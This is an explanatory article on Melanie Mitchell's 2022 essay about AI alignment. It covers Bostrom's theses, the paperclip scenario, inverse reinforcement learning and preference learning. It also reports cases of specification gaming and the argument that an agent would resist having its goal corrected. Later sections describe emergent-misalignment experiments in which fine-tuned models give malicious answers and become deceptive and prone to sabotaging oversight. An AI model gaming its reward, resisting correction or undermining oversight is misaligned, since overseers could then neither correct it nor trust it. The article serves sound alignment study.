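# Melanie Mitchell's essay "What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?"

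## The essay and its argument

*What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* is an essay of about 1,700 words by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, published in Quanta Magazine on 13 December 2022. It is about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act on what people intend and value, not just on what they literally ask for. Mitchell doubts the best-known argument that a misaligned machine could destroy humanity, because she thinks it rests on a mistaken idea of intelligence. She also expects human values to be harder to teach than many alignment researchers think, and believes machines will first have to understand concepts roughly as people do.

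Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. On her website, *Melanie Mitchell*, she describes research that combines AI, cognitive science and complex systems, with a particular interest in abstraction and analogy. In 1988 she and Douglas Hofstadter were already publishing on Copycat, a computer model of how people make analogies, and in 2026 she was still writing papers on how to test AI systems for humanlike abstract reasoning. She also wrote a book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019).

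Quanta's contributor page, *Melanie Mitchell*, lists an earlier column from 16 December 2021 on how hard it is to test whether a machine understands anything. The alignment column followed a year later, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It doesn't mention ChatGPT, but it discusses large language models, the kind of system behind it. These are neural networks that learn to predict text and usually get further training to follow instructions. Mitchell complains that they cannot tell truth from falsehood.

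### Doing what people mean

The column opens with a command on the old Symbolics Lisp Machine on which Mitchell learned to program. After an error, she could type "DWIM", short for "Do What I Mean", and the machine would try to work out what she had meant to do, often with surprising success. Mitchell sees this as a small-scale version of alignment, since people give machines ambiguous or mistaken instructions and still want the right result.

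Mitchell also describes an image classifier whose very good results made a researcher suspicious. The researcher discovered that the program was classifying images by how long each file took to open, which worked because images of different classes were stored in databases with slightly different access times. The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna keeps a list of such cases under the name "specification gaming". Boing Boing published a selection that includes a similar case, in which a genetic algorithm inferred the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive.

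The other example is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. A programmer wanted it to stop bumping into furniture and connected it to a neural network with a reward function, which is a rule that scores states or actions and that a learning system's training pushes it to maximise. The rule came to something like this:

reward = speed − penalty × (hits on the front bumper)

The Roomba learned to drive backwards because the penalty counted only collisions at its front. In reverse, it could maintain its speed and hit chairs without being penalized.

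In each of these cases, one person wants one fairly definite thing, but "human values" covers much more. Mitchell moves from these specific wants to human values within a few lines. The alignment researchers she describes also group the two together when they say they want to align machines with human preferences, goals and values.

### Bostrom's two theses and the paperclips

Mitchell writes that alignment researchers see an existential risk in the same failure that makes the Roomba funny. She attributes the prominence of this view to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*.

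A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every field. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. By that standard, the computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good only at chess.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blogger's commentary on Bostrom's book, Bostrom seems never to define the term, but an agent's final goals are the ones that all its other goals serve.

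*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the two theses on which Mitchell concentrates. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any degree of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. Bostrom describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point is a logically possible agent. He allows for some weak constraints. For example, a very unintelligent system might be unable to have complicated motivations, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends, so a brilliant machine could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

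The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things are useful for nearly any final goal, so agents with very different final goals would all tend to seek them. For example, an agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Mitchell names survival, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. Bostrom's paper also lists preservation of the final goal itself, which Mitchell leaves out. An agent that let someone change its goal would be less likely to achieve its current one, so it has a reason to resist correction. Without this item, it is harder to see why people could not simply fix a badly chosen goal later.

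Mitchell says that Bostrom added to the two theses the assumption that researchers would soon build a superintelligence. (In 2003 he was more cautious, and saw no good reason to treat the chance of its arrival within some living people's lifetimes as negligible.) She then describes his thought experiment, in which people give a superintelligent AI the goal of maximising the production of paper clips. Because power helps with almost any goal, the machine uses its superhuman intelligence to increase its power and control first. It eventually acquires all the world's resources and turns them to making paper clips. This maximises production, but humanity dies out.

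Bostrom's 2003 version starts slightly differently, with a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake in designing the goal system and produces a machine whose top goal happens to be paper clips. The team may not have asked for paper clips. In Mitchell's version, people choose the goal and the machine carries it out to the letter, as in her Roomba example.

### The argument in five claims

Mitchell does not number her points. Put in order, they come to this.

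1. The argument for catastrophe assumes that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that people could "insert" any goal they liked into a superintelligent machine. For the definition she turns to the computer scientist Stuart Russell: an entity is intelligent, roughly, if it chooses actions that it expects to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived. Anyone who accepts both assumptions, and who also accepts that the machine would do anything to reach its goal, will arrive at Russell's conclusion that a highly competent machine and people who specify their preferences imperfectly are together enough for disaster.

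2. Human values are too subtle for current learning methods. Researchers have tried giving machines principles of moral philosophy and training language models on crowdsourced ethical judgments, and Mitchell thinks neither has been much use for reasoning about real situations. People act against their own values, values change over a lifetime and between generations, and it is unclear whose values a machine should learn. Many in the field, she reports, put most hope in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a machine observes what people do and infers the reward function that would explain it. Her examples are programs that learned video games by observing humans, and robots that learned to do backflips while people watched short clips of their attempts and picked the best. The writer Brian Christian finds it no great stretch to put "helpfulness" or "kindness" in the place of the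 backflip. Mitchell thinks he underestimates the challenge. People want truthful assistants, but they sometimes want an assistant to hold back, to protect someone's privacy or safety or to avoid an insult, and nobody can write out all such occasions in advance.

3. Before a machine can learn ethical concepts, it must grasp humanlike concepts in general, meaning concepts that it applies, and extends to new cases, much as people do. Mitchell calls this AI's most important open problem.

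4. Intelligence probably cannot be separated from goals and values. Most discussions of alignment, as she reads them, imagine a machine that beats people at every cognitive task and yet lacks common sense and has no goals of its own until somebody supplies them. She finds nothing in psychology or neuroscience to support the possibility. Human intelligence is bound up with people's goals and values, their sense of self and their social and cultural surroundings, and the idea of a "pure" intelligence apart from all this has already led AI researchers to many failed predictions. She thinks it much more likely that a generally intelligent system would have to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing of its own.

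5. Without a better understanding of what intelligence is, and of how separable it is from the rest of life, nobody can even define the alignment problem, let alone solve it. Russell urges researchers to start early, because a solution may take long to prepare. Mitchell replies that the work requires a broad scientific theory of intelligence.

This list contains two lines of argument with different implications for AI risk. If a machine's goals have to develop along with its intelligence, then the paperclip story starts from a false premise, and the danger is at least different from the one Bostrom describes. But if values are hard to teach, and machines lack the concepts they would need to learn them, then alignment is further from being solved than its own researchers think, which is a reason for concern. Mitchell does not explain how the two arguments fit together, and she nowhere says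 that a very capable AI would be safe.

### Two camps and a religion

Mitchell also describes the field as it stood in late 2022. Dozens of institutes had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on alignment, and universities and large companies were also researching it. There was little overlap between people who worried about job loss, bias, privacy violations and misinformation and people who worried about superintelligence. Without taking a side, Mitchell calls this "something of an AI culture war", in which the first group regards the second's fears as unrealistic futurism, and the second regards present harms as less urgent than a possible catastrophe.

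Mitchell then compares alignment to a religion. To many outsiders, she writes, it has revered leaders, unquestioned doctrine and disciples who fight a potentially all-powerful enemy. She adds that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had recently noted "Orthodox" and "Reform" branches of the faith. She introduces this point with "Indeed", which suggests that Aaronson supports the comparison, but he does so only partly.

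In *Reform AI Alignment*, a November 2022 blog post written midway through a year he spent at OpenAI, Aaronson answers people who call alignment a modern end-times religion. He grants that there is "some truth" in the charge and gives two replies. The first is that technology, unlike the old objects of faith, progresses whether or not anyone believes in it. The image generator DALL-E 2, for example, had not existed two years before the post. The second is that if alignment is a religion, it has grown large enough to have a Reform branch as well as an Orthodox one, whose leading figure is the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. As far as Aaronson could tell, a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and industry belonged to Reform, as he did.

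He lists eight differences of doctrine. Mitchell quotes from the third, in which the Orthodox worry almost entirely about a misaligned AI that deceives people while it works to destroy them, and Reform worries at least as much about bad people who use powerful AI as a weapon. She leaves out his details that the AI is "agentic", meaning that it pursues aims of its own, and that it destroys people on the way to maximising a "strange utility function".

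Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who holds the Orthodox view, replied point by point in the comments. He called the first four contrasts lopsided but "basically right", and the last four unfair mischaracterisations. For example, Aaronson had written that the Orthodox mainly fear an AI that goes from seeming harmless to plotting everyone's death within hours or days. Kokotajlo answered that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of much longer periods, such as six months. Aaronson had also written that Reform, unlike Orthodoxy, worries that a "pivotal act", a drastic step to stop anyone from ever building a misaligned AI, might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Kokotajlo said the Orthodox worry about that too. Aaronson considered most of this quibbling and thought they agreed on the broad outline.

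The contrast Mitchell picked holds up well in this exchange, since Kokotajlo accepted it as an accurate account of his own view. He and Aaronson disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo guessed that AI in the hands of bad people would become able to destroy the world perhaps a year before AI could do so alone, while Aaronson guessed that the gap would be decades.

The phrase "unquestioned doctrine" is less accurate. The post and its comments show people inside the field disputing its central beliefs in detail. They also make the division between Mitchell's two camps less clear. Aaronson put the chance of human extinction within a century at one in six or more, and expected AI to play some part if it happened. Yet he thought misuse by people was far more likely than the paperclip scenario, and he was working on present-day abuses such as impersonation, propaganda and academic plagiarism. If he was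 right about how many researchers held views close to his, Bostrom's argument no longer described most of the field's daily work well.

### Reception

Few people answered the column directly. The Santa Fe Institute posted a short summary with an excerpt, and the Michigan Society of Fellows, of which Mitchell is an alumna, gave it a brief notice. The most sympathetic write-up was *Santa Fe Prof Dissects End-of-World Super-AI Claims*, published by Mind Matters, a site that defends human exceptionalism. It presents her points as reasons to think that AI will not doom humanity, which goes further than she does. It then disagrees with her remedy, arguing that a theory of intelligence would need a theory of consciousness, which science may never supply.

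Mitchell is known as a sceptic well beyond the readership of this essay. Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025), in a philosophy paper on scepticism about existential risk from AI, place her with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the former politician Nick Clegg among critics who argue in the popular media that talk of existential risk distracts from present problems. That fairly describes one side of the culture war she reports in the column, but she does not make the argument there herself.

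No alignment researcher seems to have written a full-length reply. The response from that side consists of a link to the essay on a discussion forum, posted with a few lines of commentary, and one hostile comment beneath a related post, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* by Sempere (2023). The link's poster thought Mitchell had a decent grasp of the problem despite some odd misunderstandings. The commenter objected that alignment researchers do not assume anyone can insert a goal into a superintelligent machine, and that much of their worry comes from not knowing how.

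## Whether goals can be put into an intelligent machine

The paperclip story depends on several premises:

1. People build a superintelligence.
2. High intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
3. The machine has no goals of its own, and people give it one that leaves out most of what they care about.
4. More resources and more control always help with that goal, so the machine seeks them and resists any attempt to change its mind.
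5. Nobody is powerful enough to stop it.

In her Quanta Magazine essay, Mitchell mainly criticizes the idea of a machine with no goals of its own, "waiting for goals to be inserted by humans". However, the argument does not depend on this premise. It requires a superintelligence with a final goal that is bad for people, and a machine might acquire such a goal in another way, for example by accident during training.

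The critic who commented on Sempere's post thinks much of the risk is that nobody knows how to insert a goal. The critic also said it is plainly false that the orthogonality thesis describes a machine that becomes superintelligent first and gets its goals afterwards. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so a machine that developed its goals while it learned would not be a counterexample.

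But Mitchell took the language of insertion from Stuart Russell. She quotes his 2019 newspaper op-ed, which warns of disaster "if we insert the wrong objective into the machine" and the machine is more intelligent than people. Russell wrote in the same article that machines, unlike humans, have no objectives of their own, so people supply them. He was describing the standard way to build AI, which he considers a mistake. He wants machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Bostrom also wrote in 2003 that designers would be responsible for specifying a superintelligence's original motivations, and he recommended giving it an explicit goal structure with one clearly identified top goal. The critic is right about what the argument requires, but Mitchell fairly describes how its best-known proponents had presented it.

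Mitchell and the critic agree that people can't easily insert goals into an intelligent machine, but they disagree about what sort of goals it would develop. The critic concludes that a powerful machine may well end up with goals that nobody chose. Mitchell considers the paperclip machine implausible because a machine's goals would develop along with the rest of its intelligence.

### Where the paperclips came from

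The critic accepted that Mitchell's paperclip story is faithful to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but said that the book's version rests on a misunderstanding of the original idea. It is hard to say what the original was, because Bostrom uses paperclips twice in the 2003 paper. He first uses them as an example of a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, which the machine would resist any attempt to change, and he doesn't say how the machine came to have it. In the same passage, he treats a superintelligence whose only goal is to serve humanity as equally possible. The story of the programmers' mistake comes later in the paper.

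In October 2022, two months before Mitchell's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had misunderstood the paperclip example. In a 2023 forum post, *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a puzzled reader said they had seen the supposedly wrong version nearly everywhere. Someone in the replies looked into the example's history and found that Wikipedia credited Bostrom's paper, while a comment elsewhere credited a message Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list on 11 March 2003. The replies did not settle the matter.

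The entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, credits Yudkowsky with the paperclip story. Many readers took the story to be about outer alignment failure, in which people give the AI the wrong goal. According to the entry, Yudkowsky has since said that he had inner alignment failure in mind, in which people try to give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to them.

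The formal definition fits both versions. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, describes an agent that always chooses the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, its utility grows in proportion to

number of paperclips × seconds that each one lasts,

counted over the lifetime of the universe. How the agent got this goal is no part of the definition.

Yudkowsky gave his explanation almost twenty years after the event, and one person who replied to the puzzled reader wondered why Yudkowsky hadn't complained much earlier. The LessWrong entry still says that a dependably safe AI would have to be programmed with either human values or the ability to infer them. Mitchell can hardly be blamed for retelling the version that a bestseller had made famous. But her objection does not apply to the inner version, in which the paperclip goal develops inside the machine, as she says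 goals must, without anyone inserting it.

### From the 2019 op-ed to the essay

Mitchell had been arguing for three years before the essay that intelligence is bound up with goals, emotions, selfhood and culture, and her argument changed during that time.

Mitchell's op-ed *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* gives the most reassuring version of the argument. She wrote that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system whose emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated. If people ever built a generally intelligent AI, which she thought would take many decades if not centuries, it would develop its objectives by being embedded in human society and culture. Common sense, values and social judgment would temper its pursuit of them, because general intelligence "cannot exist" without these things. She suspected that even our irrational biases might be part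 of what makes us generally intelligent, but added, "I can't prove it."

In the op-ed, Mitchell also borrows Douglas Hofstadter's question of whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast. Hofstadter answered "perhaps not", because people can't use their own neurons to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might have no better access to its own circuits. Mitchell uses this against the idea that a superintelligence would combine human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision. The point about how minds are organised is good, but it provides little protection, because a language model that can write and run a short program adds as fast as any computer, much as a person does with a calculator.

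Mitchell gave the evidence in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain. She counters it with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body. Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures that control cognition are richly linked to those that control movement and the senses. Linguists and psychologists have argued that abstract concepts rest on bodily ones, partly because everyday language is full of physical metaphors. She then discusses emotions and social biases, and the "pure rationality" that she thinks Bostrom and Russell imagine.

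Her conclusion is more cautious than in 2019. She says it is "not at all clear" that the attributes can be separated, and she lists how far they can be separated as an open question. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises a talk she gave on the same theme. According to the summary, it would be hasty to assume that these attributes are only quirks of human design, because any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree.

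By the time she wrote the Quanta Magazine essay, Mitchell had dropped the claim that social judgment would restrain the machine. She still held that its goals would probably have to develop through a social and cultural upbringing, but such an upbringing can go badly.

### People, likely machines and possible minds

Mitchell doesn't always make clear whether the inseparability claim is about people, the machines that anyone is likely to build, or every possible mind.

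There is good evidence that intelligence and values develop together in people. This doesn't contradict Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows for a species in which the two happen to have developed together.

If the claim held for every possible mind, it would contradict orthogonality. The op-ed comes close to saying this with the words "cannot exist." But psychology and neuroscience study people and other animals, so they can't establish what a very different kind of machine must be like. Their lack of support for a "pure" intelligence is a reason to doubt that one is possible, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible. The other side has no strong evidence either. Russell, whom Mitchell quotes, writes that it is "easy to imagine" a general-purpose intelligence with almost any objective, but things that are easy to imagine may still be impossible. One reader of her paper gave the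 more concrete example of a chess program with plenty of computing power that would cleverly pursue the silly goal of protecting its pawns, instead of its king, at all costs. Mitchell could answer that playing chess isn't general intelligence, and that the first fallacy her paper describes is treating narrow skills as steps toward it.

Mitchell's claim is most useful as a claim about which machines are likely. This reading also fits her essay best, since she writes of what seems "much more likely". The claim is then compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only what is possible in principle, but it would make the thesis less useful for showing that catastrophe is probable. In 2012 Bostrom went beyond the thesis and suggested that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into an AI than humanlike ones. Modern training gives some reason to expect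 the opposite. Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that AI systems will occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, and that learning mostly from human writing makes them more like people. If he is right, such training is unlikely to produce a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would keep its goals assumes a definite goal structure with one top goal. He says in the same paper that the argument need not apply to people, who have competing drives and perhaps no top goal. If a machine's motives were like ours in this way, his reason for expecting it to resist correction would be weaker, a further consequence that Mitchell doesn't mention. The machine might still resist, as people often do.

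One reviewer of the 2021 paper found it plausible that advanced AI would have emotions, cultural biases, a strong sense of self and common sense, but pointed out that sociopaths have all of these too, and nobody would want them to have superhuman intelligence. Mitchell might reply that sociopaths lack some of the social emotions she has in mind, but many of them are intelligent anyway, so general intelligence evidently doesn't require those emotions. Either way, the restraint she expected in 2019 does not follow from intelligence alone. The objection doesn't refute her claim about which machines are likely, since sociopaths also grew up in a human culture, but it makes that claim much less reassuring.

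### A model trained to write insecure code

Researchers have since found a way to observe how a language model's values are connected to the other things it learns. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

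Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it. They tested each model on 44 prompts, including one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers, counting one as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The team also wrote training sets of bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and all of them caused broad misalignment. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

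Models that learned from secure code or correct advice did not become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misalignment also disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. So the insecure code alone cannot be the cause. It also matters what kind of assistant would write such code in the situation described. Missing safety training was not the cause either, because Wang and colleagues got similar results from fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had any.

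The rate of misaligned answers depends on the model and the training data. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, which mixed good and bad training examples, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause some misalignment, but with insecure code it took 75%.

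Their explanation is that the model, when it first learns to predict words, may learn to imitate all the characters in its training text, including the nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens the characters who would give such answers, so the model also adopts their other behaviour. To test this, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they amplified it in the original GPT-4o, the model began to answer like a comic-book villain. Suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

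Later work supports the idea that the personas exist before harmful fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model. The researchers identified a set of persona directions in the model's internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning. When they blocked these directions during the fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to the untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds that behaviour spreads further when the model learns it in a role close to its default persona. In one test, the model learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) while playing a "Competitor". The researchers measured how far the habit stayed confined to that role, and the score fell from 34.6 points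 to 2.0 when they first trained the role to respond more like the default persona.

This is close to what Mitchell would predict. Nobody tried to make GPT-4o want to harm people. It came to want this, or at least to talk as if it did, because its values were connected to everything else it had learned from human culture. Training on internet text doesn't provide the body or social life that Mitchell has in mind, but it seems to be enough to connect a model's values to the rest of what it learns.

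This is also consistent with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. A fluent, capable model can have decent or vicious values, and a few thousand training examples can decide which. The experiments cannot confirm the thesis for superintelligence, and a malicious answer to a test question does not amount to a lasting final goal. Still, they count against the hope that a machine trained on human culture will automatically become decent, since that culture includes villains too. The values that emerged were familiar human vices rather than an alien goal like maximizing paperclips. That is some evidence for Pope's view of which machines are likely, but it doesn't show that those machines would be safe.

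The experiments also suggest a more precise version of the point on which Mitchell and her critic agree, which is that changing a model's values can be easy, but it is hard to change only what one intends to and to know in advance what else will change. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from the insecure-code model in 35 short training steps, and training on correct health advice worked almost as well as training on secure code. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

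### Whether alignment has to wait for a theory of intelligence

Mitchell's closing call for a theory of intelligence doesn't rebut Russell's argument for starting early. If solving the alignment problem requires such a theory, and the theory is far off, preparation will take longer than Russell thought, which is more reason to begin now.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a forum essay from the alignment side, accepts part of Mitchell's view. It argues that people who want to aim an AI at something need to understand it better, but that the same understanding also helps them make it more capable. The author guesses that the first big gains in capability will come before the first big gains in alignment. On this view, a theory of intelligence would be both useful and dangerous, and waiting for one would carry its own risks.

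Mitchell's earlier paper contains a case for working without a general theory of intelligence. In it she compares AI to alchemy and calls for a move to real science, but she also quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who observed in 1977 that the alchemists' practical experience provided the data from which chemistry could develop. The research on emergent misalignment looks much like the practical work Winograd described. Without such a theory, the researchers chose a working definition of misalignment, found conditions that did and didn't produce it, traced it to something inside the model and largely reversed it.

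Their definition had gaps, so Mitchell has a point here. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out answers in which a model only expressed a desire for more power, although seeking power is central to Bostrom's argument. They also trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, yet it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A team that relied on the main test would have judged it safe. The researchers caught the problem with further tests, and also noticed that the toxic persona feature had become more active.

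## Whether machines can learn human values from people

Even if people could change a machine's values at will, they would still need to convey which values it should have. Nobody can write them all down, so researchers try to have machines learn them from what people do or choose. Mitchell's doubts about this approach in her Quanta Magazine essay mainly concern inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

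### What behaviour reveals

IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. A policy π is a rule for what to do in each situation, and V(π, R) is the total reward that someone can expect from following π if the reward function is R, with later rewards usually counting for less. Given the observed policy π*, the task is to find an R for which

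V(π*, R) ≥ V(π, R) for every other policy π,

wherever the person starts.

Many functions pass this test. If R is zero everywhere, both sides are zero and the condition holds whatever the person did. Doubling every reward in a function that fits gives another that fits. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and suggested rules of thumb for choosing among the functions. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they preferred functions under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, which rules out the all-zero function, and functions that give small rewards in only a few states. These rules make the problem easy to compute, but the function they select may not describe what the person wants.

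Mitchell's example of truthfulness shows why this matters. Suppose a machine observes Ana, who answers her colleagues' questions truthfully, with one exception. When somebody asks why a colleague has been away, she keeps quiet, although the colleague has told her in confidence about an illness and would be upset if she passed it on. Here are two reward functions that would explain her record:

- Privacy: +1 for a true answer, −3 for breaking a confidence.
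- Tact: +1 for a true answer, −3 for upsetting someone.

Keeping quiet scores 0 under both, so Ana should tell the truth whenever it scores more than 0.

| Question to Ana | Score for the truth under "privacy" | Score for the truth under "tact" |
|---|---|---|
| When does the meeting start? | 1 | 1 |
| Why was our colleague away? | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Was my speech any good? (It was dull.) | 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

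The first two rows are the machine's evidence, and the functions give the same result for both. In the third row, a new case, a machine that had chosen "privacy" would tell the speaker that the speech was dull, while one that had chosen "tact" would say nothing.

The machine could settle this by watching what Ana says about a bad speech. But then it would also need to see what she does when the speaker has asked for honest criticism, or is about to give the same speech to investors, and so on. Mitchell's point that such occasions are innumerable is a good argument against learning from a record of behaviour alone. The example also makes the machine's task look easier than it is, because it assumes the machine already understands what a confidence is and what it means to upset someone. Mitchell thinks machines must acquire these concepts first.

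### People who act against their values

Mitchell points out that people are often irrational and act against their values. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers what people want from what they do, commonly handles this by assuming that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption works for random mistakes but fails for repeated ones. If someone files their tax return late every year, IRL would wrongly infer that they want to pay the fines.

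In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function R plus a "planner" p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The machine has access only to the resulting behaviour, p(R) = π*, and has to infer both R and p from it.

Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the person's behaviour whatever the reward function is. Ana might value truth and discretion and be good at acting on them. She might instead want to lie and betray confidences, but always do the opposite of what she wants. Or she might want nothing and act from habit. Watching her in more situations helped with the speech, but it would not help here, because all three accounts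 predict the same behaviour in every situation.

Scientists normally choose the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and they find that this measure favours the wrong answers. The account in which Ana wants nothing is about as short as possible, since it needs little more than a description of her behaviour. The account in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want is barely longer than the sensible one, because it only reverses two signs.

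The sensible account of a person is probably longer than the simplest ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such facts. The paper supports its conjecture about length with qualitative arguments, and the results on simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

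Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. This makes Mitchell's remark about irrationality more precise. Without such assumptions, irrational people's values are impossible to learn from any amount of observation, not just harder to learn.

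However, the paper does not show that machines can't learn human values, and it calls its result "no reason for despair". People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. Language models also learn from vast amounts of text in which people say what they want and regret what they did. Treating a smoker's wish to quit as better evidence of their values than the next cigarette is a normative assumption, but most people already make it.

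### How the robot learned its backflip

The backflip robot, which Mitchell gives as an example of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), learned by preference learning. In this method, people choose between pairs of outputs, and the system fits a reward function to their choices and then trains on it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks that people can recognise but can't demonstrate. Nobody can show a one-legged simulated robot how to do a backflip, so there is no human behaviour from which IRL could infer a reward function.

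In their method, the robot tries things out, and a person sees two clips of one or two seconds each and says which is better. A neural network estimates how much reward each moment deserves and adjusts its estimates to fit the person's choices. Meanwhile the robot trains to get as much of the estimated reward as it can, which produces new clips to compare. If r_A and r_B are the total estimated rewards of clips A and B, then the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

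P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

For example, if r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If the rewards are equal, it is 50%. This is the noisy-rationality assumption again, applied to choices between clips. The team also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

The researchers made the 900 comparisons for the backflip themselves, in less than an hour. They found that feedback had to continue throughout training. When they collected it all at the start, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally forever. Like the Roomba driving backwards, it did well on a reward function that left out part of what people wanted.

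The LessWrong user who linked to Mitchell's essay also thought she had misreported the field. The user was surprised to read that many alignment researchers considered IRL the most promising path, and wondered whether she had conflated it with cooperative IRL. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) defines the cooperative version as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The person therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, whereas ordinary IRL assumes the person acts without trying to teach.

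The poster may well be right about where the claim came from, since Mitchell relies heavily on Stuart Russell, who helped develop both methods. The claim fits his part of the field better than it fits the large AI companies. OpenAI's alignment plan of August 2022 began with training on human feedback, and the company had used preference learning to make ChatGPT. But Mitchell's mistake about the backflip is small, because Christiano and colleagues say their method could count as a special case of cooperative IRL in which the person can communicate only by stating preferences.

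The distinction between inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and preference learning still matters for Mitchell's argument because they have different weaknesses. IRL relies on people showing what they value through their behaviour, which they often fail to do. Preference learning only requires them to recognise what they value, which is easier, but they may prefer an answer because it flatters them or sounds confident, and the method treats that choice like any other.

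### Whose values

Mitchell also writes that it isn't clear whose values machines should learn. Russell considers this question a misunderstanding of his proposal. His reply, much of it from his 2019 book, appears in Nathan Gardels's Noema Magazine article *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell says he wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, and doesn't want to put any value system into them. He says a machine could in principle keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth.

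Russell also doesn't want to equip machines with "ethics" for resolving moral dilemmas. He says that a dilemma has good arguments on both sides, so machines could get most of them wrong without causing a catastrophe, and that the survival of the human race isn't a dilemma. He would rather speak of preferences than values, since he just wants machines to "give me the right pizza" and not accidentally destroy humanity.

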